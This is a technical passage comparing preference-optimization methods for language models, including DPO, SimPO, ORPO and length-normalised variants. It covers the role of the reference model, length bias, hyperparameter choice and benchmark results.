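(This λ is unrelated to ORPO's.) At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. In the worked pair, the weight has since fallen to σ(−0.7), or 0.33, because the policy now favors the better answer more than the reference model does. Without the reference term, the weight would be σ(3.0), or 0.95. Training would then treat the pair as badly misranked, mostly because the better answer is long.

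### DPO's score against the policy's probabilities

The margin also explains Meng and colleagues' finding that DPO's score and the policy's own probabilities rank the responses differently in many pairs. Suppose two responses have the same length, and the reference model gives the rejected one a summed log-probability 10 higher. With β = 0.1, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is −1. If training halves the chosen response's deficit to 5, the value inside the sigmoid is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. DPO then scores the chosen response higher, even though the policy still makes the rejected one about 150 times as probable.

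This disagreement isn't necessarily harmful. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with different values of β. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model. They checked how often DPO's score and the policy's own probability each ranked held-out pairs correctly. They summed log-probabilities, whereas Meng and colleagues averaged them, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

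| β | Pairs DPO's score ranks correctly | Pairs the policy's probability ranks correctly | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4% |

Weakening the reference constraint made the policy's probabilities match the labels more often, as Meng and colleagues would want. The win rate also rose at first, but fell sharply at β = 0.005, where the match was best. A second model, Tülu 2 7B, stopped producing usable text at that setting, although its probabilities ranked 68% of pairs correctly. So the disagreement exists, but reducing it doesn't reliably produce a better model.

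Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the cause of the collapse. At low β, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed enormously. For scale, they note that a drop of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The end-of-response token lost the most probability, and models trained with a lower β also wrote longer answers. DPO's constraint applies to the total for a whole response, so it doesn't prevent such large changes in a few tokens.

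### What SimPO assumes instead

*AlphaDPO* (2024) also interprets SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, and presents a theorem that substituting a uniform model into the DPO loss gives the SimPO loss, up to the constant γ. A uniform model carries no information about which response was better or easier to produce. SimPO therefore uses the same target margin for every pair, regardless of how likely the chosen response was relative to the rejected one before training.

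The worked pair shows why this reading needs averaged log-probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform model gives each token a log-probability of −11.5. If these were summed, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ would be 0.1 × 50 × −11.5, or about −58, only because the chosen response has 50 more tokens. The loss would be practically zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the pair. With averages, the margin is zero, so γ still has to be set some other way.

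*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO by closely following the derivation of DPO. It replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where α is the size of the bonus. Solving for the reward gives $\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels within a pair, as $\log Z$ does in DPO, which leaves a preference loss with no reference model.

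To get from this loss to SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün add the division by length and the target margin, and they say that neither follows from the derivation. The loss that does follow uses summed log-probabilities, and Liu and colleagues had already tested it. At its best β, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 12.8%, against 16.3% for DPO, and its answers were more than twice as long. Its probabilities ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for DPO, which is further evidence that a good ranking doesn't guarantee good answers. The theory therefore justifies a loss that works rather poorly, and SimPO's success depends on the length division and the margin, which the theory doesn't supply.

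### Using a different reference model

DPO's reference model is normally the model that training starts from, but the loss does not require this. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models instead, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table gives the length-controlled win rate at the best β for each combination.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
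|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 were each trained with two stronger reference models, and each improved with only one of them and got worse with the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model has to be similar to the model being trained. Mistral 7B did best with another Mistral model, and Tülu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. This evidence covers only four combinations, and the gain for Tülu 2 was under one point. Llama 3 and Tülu 2 split text into tokens differently, but this didn't prevent the gain because DPO only needs the total log-probability of each response.

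In both successful cases, the best β was 1.0, about 50 to 100 times as high as when the model served as its own reference. A high β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and Mistral 7B scored 20.3%, almost the same as the reference model's 20.6%. Part of the gain may therefore come from imitating a better model rather than from the preference pairs.

Another option is to update the reference model during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "stale reference model problem", in which the policy moves further from a fixed reference model as it improves, until the penalty for doing so prevents further progress. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) propose two kinds of update, which they call TR-DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model at regular intervals. A soft update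 blends a share of the policy's weights into the reference model at every step.

In the worked pair, a hard update would change $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ from −3.7 to −3.0. The gap would drop from 0.7 to 0, and the pair's weight would rise from 0.33 back to 0.5, so the policy would learn from the pair as strongly as it did at the start of training. This removes the limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that keeping the reference fixed is riskier, because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and the shrinking weights then make the decline hard to reverse. In a toy problem that they ran 100 times, DPO shifted probability onto sequences that weren't in the training data, while TR-DPO shifted it away from them.

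On Llama 3 8B, TR-DPO with hard updates reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.7% in the Base setup, compared with 18.2% for DPO, and 42.8% in the Instruct setup, compared with 40.3%. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from Meng and colleagues rather than running DPO themselves. In the Instruct setup, they also sampled eight responses per prompt to build their pairs, while Meng and colleagues sampled five. Some of the difference could therefore come from the data or the training details.

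Their direct comparisons had more modest results. They trained Pythia models, which are small open models, with both methods and had GPT-4 choose between the answers. With hard updates on a dialogue dataset, TR-DPO won more often than it lost at all three model sizes, by 2 to 5 percentage points. On summaries of Reddit posts, it won by 5 points at 2.8 billion parameters and by 8 at 6.9 billion, but lost by almost 4 at 12 billion. Each comparison used 500 samples, so most of these margins could be due to chance.

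Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, first trains a model with DPO or SimPO. It then goes back to the original SFT model and trains that with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference. In the worked pair, the new reference model would have the trained log-probabilities of −80 and −50, and the policy would start again from −85 and −48. The weight at the start would be σ(−3.0 + 3.7), or 0.67, instead of 0.5. Pairs that the model learned well in the first run thus get more weight in the second, while pairs on which it made no progress stay at 0.5 or lower. Since noisy or mislabelled pairs are often hard to learn, this could reduce their influence.

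Across four setups with 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, Pre-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.5 points over the first run. The largest gain, from 13.1% to 18.1%, came when a SimPO model was the reference for a small Llama model. Pre-DPO requires twice as much training, so Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two passes over the data. On the instruction-tuned 3B Llama model, the second pass lowered the win rate from 36.3% to 35.2%, while Pre-DPO raised it to 39.3%. This is the cleanest evidence that the choice of reference model matters, because the data, the starting model and the amount of training were the same.

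### Small learning rates in place of a reference model

Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near the starting model. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, a varied dataset, and the tendency of large language models to learn new material without forgetting old with keeping it close. They measured the KL divergence between the SimPO policy and the starting model on the chosen responses of held-out pairs and found it reasonably small. The divergence could be larger on responses that the policy writes itself.

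After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at maths and general knowledge. The team then retrained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 9B, each at three learning rates, and tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

| Model | Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
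|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Before SimPO | 51.1% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7% | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

For Llama 3, doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ added 9 points to the chat benchmark win rate but took almost 20 points off the GSM8K score. The higher rate is the better choice only if you look at the chat benchmark alone, but Meng and colleagues used it for their release. Gemma 2's results hardly changed with the learning rate. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two models but don't identify it, so a learning rate that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

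A small learning rate isn't a precise substitute for a reference model. It slows every change equally, whereas the reference model reduces the updates from pairs on which the policy has already improved. Small learning rates aren't unique to SimPO either, since Meng and colleagues searched the same range for DPO.

The fixed dataset may also protect SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Instead of learning from a fixed dataset of summaries, the models generated new ones throughout training, and a reward model scored them. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. When an entropy bonus replaced the penalty, models of all three sizes learned to exploit the reward model at that rate.

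At a tenth of that learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model trained well, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point even at the lower rate. These were single runs, and they tested the objective behind SimPO's derivation, not the SimPO loss itself. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed pairs and target margin partly substitute for a reference model.

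### GSM8K scores and ORPO's SFT term

ORPO replaces the reference model with its SFT term, which keeps the probability of the chosen response up. Meng and colleagues trained the same SFT model with each method and tested whether the resulting models kept their arithmetic ability. They did this in the Base and Instruct setups for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. These GSM8K scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table, because the prompts here include five worked examples and the earlier ones had none.

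| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 50.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 64.6% | 50.7% |

DPO's reference model didn't reliably preserve arithmetic performance. Llama-3-Instruct lost 19 points with DPO, slightly more than with SimPO, and Mistral-Base lost about the same with either method. In the other two settings, the drop was 5 and 7 points smaller with DPO than with SimPO. Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so some of these differences may come from the learning rate rather than the loss function.

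ORPO kept the most in three of the four settings. Meng and colleagues credit its SFT term and describe ORPO as the exception to a general pattern of losses. But ORPO also lost about 4 points in each Instruct setting, and it did worse than DPO on Mistral-Instruct. Retaining old skills can't raise a score above its starting point, so it doesn't explain ORPO's 14-point gain on Mistral-Base. Imitating the chosen responses in UltraFeedback probably taught this weakly trained model something about working through problems. The Instruct models had less to gain because they had generated their chosen responses themselves.

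Results for other methods in the same experiment make the SFT term look less decisive. RRHF, an older ranking method, adds an SFT loss and uses no reference model, yet its score on Mistral-Base fell from 28.1% to 4.8%. KTO, a relative of DPO that has a reference model and no SFT loss, rose to 38.5% in the same setting. ORPO may also have kept more arithmetic ability partly because it changed the model less. On Llama-3-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 14 for DPO and 19 for SimPO.

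Meng and colleagues tested the effect of an SFT term more directly by adding one to SimPO. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct again, but with a stronger reward model to pick the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| SimPO with SFT loss | 41.4% | 64.1% |
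| ORPO | 38.1% | 66.7% |

Adding the SFT loss recovered about two thirds of the arithmetic performance that SimPO had lost, but lowered its win rate by 12 points. Both results were then close to ORPO's. This suggests that, in this setting, the SFT term accounts for much of the difference between the two methods, and for more of it than the choice between odds and average log-probabilities does.

Lowering the learning rate may preserve arithmetic ability with a smaller reduction in win rate than adding an SFT loss. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO without an SFT loss had a win rate of 44.6%, higher than the 41.4% it reached with one, and its GSM8K score dropped by only 1.5 points. That drop was measured on the version of the test without examples, which seems to be more sensitive than the version with five. The SimPO model with the 53.7% win rate dropped 21 points without examples and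 13 with five. Meng and colleagues report only one run with the SFT loss, so a smaller weight on it might narrow the difference.

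## Response length: summed against averaged log-probabilities

A summed log-probability falls with almost every extra token, so the difference between two sums partly reflects the lengths of the responses. ORPO and SimPO avoid this by averaging over tokens. DPO uses sums and relies on the reference model to cancel most of the effect of length.

### How sums favor short responses at first and long ones later

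In the worked pair, the log-probabilities sum to −80 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one. A loss that compared these sums directly would push the policy to inflate the probability of the chosen response, which is longer. If the rejected response stayed at −50, the chosen response's average log-probability would have to rise from −0.8 to −0.5 for the sums to be equal. Many updates like this teach the policy to give high probabilities to the tokens of long responses in general.

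Pairs with a shorter chosen response don't balance this out. Their sums usually rank the two responses correctly from the start, so the loss is small and the policy learns little from them. Meng and colleagues saw the result when they trained SimPO without length normalisation. In training pairs where the chosen response was shorter, the model tended to give the rejected response the higher average log-probability. With normalisation, the chosen response had the higher average whatever the difference in length.

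### Why longer responses dominate DPO's gradient

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\lambda_{\text{pair}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $\lambda_{\text{pair}}$ is the pair's weight, 0.33 in the worked example. Each of the two gradients in the brackets is a sum with one term per token, so a longer response contributes more terms. SimPO's gradient has the same form, but it divides each response's sum by its number of tokens.

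With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies every token's gradient in the worked pair by 0.033, so the chosen response has a total weight of 3.3 and the rejected one 1.7. SimPO, with β = 2 and γ = 1, gives each response a total weight of 1.29, or 0.013 per token for the chosen response and 0.026 for the rejected one. In DPO, a pair of 500-token responses also has ten times the total weight of a pair of 50-token responses if $\lambda_{\text{pair}}$ is the same. These totals overstate the imbalance somewhat, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel and tokens that the policy already predicts with near certainty add almost nothing.

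*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) differentiates the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The size of the chosen response's derivative, divided by that of the rejected one, is $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. In the worked pair this ratio is $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion, mostly because the chosen response is longer. But the ratio depends on the choice of variable. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal in size. The number of tokens therefore explains DPO's sensitivity to length better than this ratio does.

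LD-DPO aims to reduce DPO's sensitivity to response length. It counts tokens fully up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies the log-probabilities of the longer response's remaining tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. The LD-DPO paper reports responses 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's, with better benchmark results.

### How far the reference model corrects for length

Meng and colleagues describe DPO's reward as "implicitly normalized by the reference model". This is accurate at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero regardless of its length.

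Once training begins, the correction is only partial. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out that DPO's implicit reward is a sum of token-level log-ratios. If the policy raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, a 100-token response gains 5 and a 50-token response gains 2.5. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) states that the reward tends to increase with length. More precisely, the size of the reward grows, since a response whose tokens have lost probability gets a more negative reward the longer it is. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, describe DPO's normalisation as implicit but note that the variance of its reward still increases with length.

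DPO can turn a small length bias in the data into a large one in the model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets with human labels. In the dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower β made them even longer.

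Meng and colleagues measured the remaining bias as the Spearman correlation between response length and average log-probability on held-out responses. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. The reference model thus removes part of the bias, and averaging removes more. SimPO's correlation is close to that of the model before preference training, so normalisation mostly stopped training from strengthening the existing link between length and probability, but didn't remove it.

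### Averaging in ORPO and SimPO

ORPO averages over tokens in both its preference term and its SFT term. The SimPO-like approximation of the preference term given earlier is also an upper bound, as Zhao and colleagues prove. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the geometric-mean token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the bound is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w}-\log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right)\;\le\;-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log P_w-\log P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

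To prove the bound, hold $P_l$ fixed and subtract the expression inside the right-hand sigmoid from the one inside the left. The difference is zero when $P_w = P_l$. Its derivative with respect to $P_w$ is

$$\frac{1}{P_w}\left(\frac{1}{1-P_w}-\frac{1}{1-P_l}\right)$$

which is positive when $P_w$ is above $P_l$ and negative when it is below. The difference therefore never drops below zero, and since a larger value inside the sigmoid means a smaller loss, ORPO's term never exceeds the bound. Zhao and colleagues assume that the chosen response has the higher average, but the same derivative shows that the bound holds without this assumption.

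In the worked pair, the preference term is 0.538 and the bound is 0.547. The bound becomes loose when $P_w$ and $P_l$ are far apart. For example, with $P_w$ = 0.8 and $P_l$ = 0.2, the term is 0.06 and the bound is 0.16. ORPO's preference term therefore behaves like a length-normalised loss mainly on pairs that the model hasn't yet separated, which are also the pairs with the larger gradients.

Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPO in both Mistral 7B setups, which shows how much it contributes. AlpacaEval 2 measures length in characters and Arena-Hard in tokens.

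| | Mistral-Base, SimPO | Mistral-Base, no normalisation | Mistral-Instruct, SimPO | Mistral-Instruct, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 21.5% | 11.9% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 16.6% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 16.3% |
| Average length, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,868 | 2,345 | 2,193 | 2,067 |
| Average length, Arena-Hard | 699 | 851 | 539 | 679 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in both setups, and in Mistral-Instruct it was only two points above the starting model. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the outputs. But extra length can't explain the whole drop, because on AlpacaEval 2 the unnormalised Mistral-Instruct model wrote slightly shorter responses than the normalised one and still scored 13 points lower.

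The choice of β is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because the summed loss that Liu, Liu and Cohan tested without a reference model reached only 12.8% even with a tuned β. It could still explain part of the drop, since a β suited to averages is far too large for sums.

### SimPO's outputs are often longer than DPO's

SimPO's lower correlation between length and probability doesn't mean its answers are shorter. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the AlpacaEval 2 responses in Meng and colleagues' four setups.

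| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,475 | 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,022 | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,628 | 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,888 | 1,825 |

SimPO's responses were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three settings and 3% shorter in the fourth. ORPO's were about as long as DPO's except in Mistral-Instruct. The correlation describes how a model scores existing text, whereas output length also depends on when the model stops generating.

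Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. Mistral-Instruct is an exception in their results, with 32.1% length-controlled and 34.8% raw. DPO's length-controlled rate was also higher than its raw rate in all four settings, so the comparison doesn't distinguish SimPO from DPO. SimPO still beat DPO after the correction for length, which is better evidence for their claim.

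In other experiments, SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to label Llama-3-Instruct's responses, SimPO's answers averaged 1,777 characters and DPO's 2,000. Zhao and colleagues, with the same model and reward model, measured 1,730 and 1,989 after one pass over the data. When Ahrabian and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on safety and helpfulness pairs, their best SimPO model's answers were 22.9% shorter than their best DPO model's. The starting model and the data thus affect which method produces longer answers, and averaging alone doesn't guarantee shorter ones.

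### Length-normalised DPO

Length normalisation doesn't require giving up the reference model. Length-normalised DPO, or LN-DPO, divides each of DPO's log-ratios by the length of its response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\right)$$

In the worked pair, the log-ratios of 5 and −2 become 0.05 and −0.04 per token. The gap is only 0.09 before multiplying by β, so β has to be much larger than in ordinary DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) averages the two lengths in each pair and multiplies DPO's β by the median of these averages. For this pair alone, that would raise β from 0.1 to 7.5 and give a gap of 0.675, close to DPO's 0.7. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses β = 5.

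Ahrabian and colleagues note that LN-DPO resembles SimPO with a separate margin for each pair. The margin is the reference model's average log-probability for the chosen response minus its average for the rejected one, here −0.85 − (−0.96) = 0.11. Pairs that the reference model already separates well therefore get a larger target. The researchers suggest that this could make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels, because it concentrates less on pairs whose labels have little support from the reference model.

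The table shows what happened to the length-controlled win rate when Meng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues added normalisation to DPO.

| Model | Training responses | DPO | LN-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (Meng and colleagues) | Other models' | 15.1% | 21.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct (Meng and colleagues) | Its own | 26.8% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Zhao and colleagues) | Its own | 41.9% | 44.3% |

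On Mistral-Base, normalisation closed almost all of the gap between DPO and SimPO, which scored 21.5%. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered DPO's score by 5 points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to a strong length bias in the original UltraFeedback pairs used for Mistral-Base, whereas the chosen and rejected responses for Mistral-Instruct are of similar length. Measurements by Pan and colleagues are consistent with this. The normalised length difference within pairs averaged 0.465 in the original UltraFeedback data but only 0.296 and 0.224 in two versions with responses resampled from Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

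That may explain why normalisation didn't help Mistral-Instruct, but not why it hurt. If both responses in a pair have $n$ tokens, LN-DPO is the same as DPO with β divided by $n$. For such pairs, normalising therefore changes only the effective β, which is lower for long pairs than for short ones. The 5-point drop could come from that variation, from the β that Meng and colleagues chose, or partly from chance.

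The Llama 3 result also weakens the explanation, since normalisation helped even though the model had generated its own training responses. The raw win rate rose only from 42.3% to 42.4%, while the average response length fell from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. Most of the benefit therefore came from shorter responses of the same quality. Even after Zhao and colleagues tuned β, DPO's implicit correction for length evidently left room for improvement.

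On Phi-3 Medium, the best length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) model gave responses 15.9% shorter than the best DPO model's, and a separate reward model scored the two about the same. LN-DPO was also less sensitive to its settings than DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that length normalisation can harm instruction-following, but gives no measurements. Tülu 3 uses the length-normalised loss for its preference stage.

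### R-DPO's explicit length penalty

Park and colleagues instead add a price for length to the RLHF objective. Their method, R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where α is the price per token. The derivation then runs as it does for DPO. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives DPO's expression plus $\alpha|y|$. The loss becomes

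$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The plus sign looks like a bonus for long chosen responses, but it has the opposite effect. The extra term brings the pair closer to its target without any change in the policy, so the policy has less reason to raise the longer response. With α = 0.01, the value inside the sigmoid in the worked pair rises from 0.7 to 1.2, and the pair's weight drops from 0.33 to 0.23. If the chosen response were the shorter one by 50 tokens and the log-ratios were unchanged, the weight would rise to 0.45. (Zhao and colleagues print the loss with a minus sign, which would encourage length.)

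The penalty kept the Pythia models' answers much closer in length to those of the SFT model. At the same β, it changed win rates only slightly, and not significantly in statistical terms. But it made a low β usable, because penalised models trained with one wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models with β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, R-DPO's AlpacaEval 2 responses were 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate was higher than DPO's in three of four settings, by at most 2.3 points.

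*DPO Unchained* (2025) shows that averaging can also be written as a length term, because a response's average log-probability equals its summed log-probability plus some positive number times its length. In the worked pair, that number is 0.79 for the chosen response and 0.98 for the rejected one. R-DPO uses one α for the whole dataset, whereas averaging in effect uses a different one for each response. Averaging is therefore simpler to use, but it has no separate setting for the strength of the length correction.

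### The length bias that averaging leaves

Averaged log-probabilities have their own length bias. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan et al., 2024) plots the average negative log-probability of UltraFeedback responses against their length for the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B base models. The average falls as responses get longer, probably because a longer text gives the model more context for predicting each next token. A long response can therefore have a higher average log-probability than a short one without being any better.

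They argue that this creates a shortcut in SimPO, ORPO and LN-DPO. Short responses tend to have lower average log-probabilities, so a model could lower the scores of its bad responses by ending them early, without learning what makes them bad. They call this the URSLA shortcut, after their conjecture that uncertainty falls with length.

The bias is well supported, but the shortcut is less convincing for training on a fixed dataset. Each rejected response has a fixed length, so the loss can change only the probabilities of its tokens. These usually include the end-of-response token, and making it less likely discourages the model from stopping there. SimPO's outputs also don't suggest widespread truncation, since on Mistral-Base they were twice as long as the starting model's. The argument applies better to training in rounds, where the model writes new responses whose lengths can change.

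Gupta and colleagues' own method, REFA, penalises the probability of ending a response before it reaches the length of the longest response to the same prompt. Trained with REFA in rounds, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% and a raw win rate of 60.3%. REFA also trains on several responses per prompt at once, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The higher raw rate suggests that the model's answers gained from being long.

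## Beta, gamma and lambda: what they control and how carefully they must be set

DPO and SimPO both use the symbol β, but they multiply it by different quantities. SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens, which makes it much smaller in magnitude, so a β that suits DPO is far too small for SimPO. ORPO's published loss has no β, and its only setting is λ, which weights one part of the loss against the other.

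### What β multiplies

The table shows the quantity that β multiplies in each loss, with its value for the worked pair.

| Method | What β multiplies | Value in the worked pair | Usual β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Difference between summed log-ratios | 7 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | Difference between average log-ratios | 0.09 | 1 to 5 |
| SimPO | Difference between average log-probabilities | 0.2 | 2 to 10 |

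The β values in the first two rows are closer than they look. For two 100-token responses, a β of 5 in length-normalised DPO has the same effect as a β of 0.05 in DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues got most of their best length-normalised DPO models with β between 1 and 2, while Limite 1B was trained with a β of 5. SimPO's β can't be converted in a similar way because its loss has no reference term.

In DPO, β also controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. SimPO's β isn't derived from such a penalty, but it has a similar effect in practice. When Meng and colleagues raised β, the KL divergence from the starting model fell with both methods, though more strongly with DPO. On Mistral-Base, a smaller β gave a better win rate despite the larger divergence, and they suggest staying close to a weak starting model isn't worthwhile. Llama-3-Instruct, a stronger starting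 model, did better with SimPO's β set to 10.

### How β changes the weight of each pair

Let $d$ be the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's. SimPO's loss widens this gap with a force of

$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)$$

β appears twice, so it does more than scale the update. *ξ-DPO* points out that a larger β strengthens the updates from pairs in the wrong order and weakens those from pairs that the model already separates well. With γ = 0 and β = 2, a pair with $d$ = −0.5 has a force of 1.46 and a pair with $d$ = 0.5 has 0.54. With β = 10, the forces are 9.93 and 0.07. The misranked pair thus goes from 2.7 times the weight of the other to 148 times. These ratios matter more than the absolute sizes, because the Adam optimizer largely cancels changes in the overall scale of the gradient.

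A high β therefore concentrates training on misranked pairs. This helps if their labels are right, but it also gives mislabelled pairs more influence.

The best β for DPO depends on the data too. *ξ-DPO* cites results from β-DPO, a method that adjusts β during training. On pairs with a small reward gap between the two responses, DPO's win rate fell from 43% to 33% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5. On pairs with a large gap, it rose from 7% to 31%. A β chosen for DPO on one dataset may therefore work badly on another.

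### SimPO's target is γ divided by β

SimPO's target for the gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses is γ/β. With that ratio held fixed, β controls how sharply the updates fade once a pair passes the target. The sigmoid factor in the gradient is 0.5 at the target. When the gap exceeds the target by 0.2, the factor falls to 0.40 with β = 2 and to 0.12 with β = 10.

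The table gives the target for each of Meng and colleagues' published settings. The last column converts the target into the ratio of a typical chosen token's probability to a typical rejected token's.

| Setting | β | γ | Target γ/β | Token probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
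| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

SimPO's target for Mistral-Base is that chosen tokens are typically about 2.2 times as probable as rejected ones. γ alone can be misleading. When Meng and colleagues switched to a stronger reward model for Llama-3-Instruct, they raised γ from 1.4 to 3, but the target margin, γ/β, fell from 0.56 to 0.30 because they also quadrupled β.

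The SimPO paper generally recommends a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. But in two of its four original settings, the best γ was outside that range, at 1.6 and 0.3, so the recommended ranges are only a starting point for a search.

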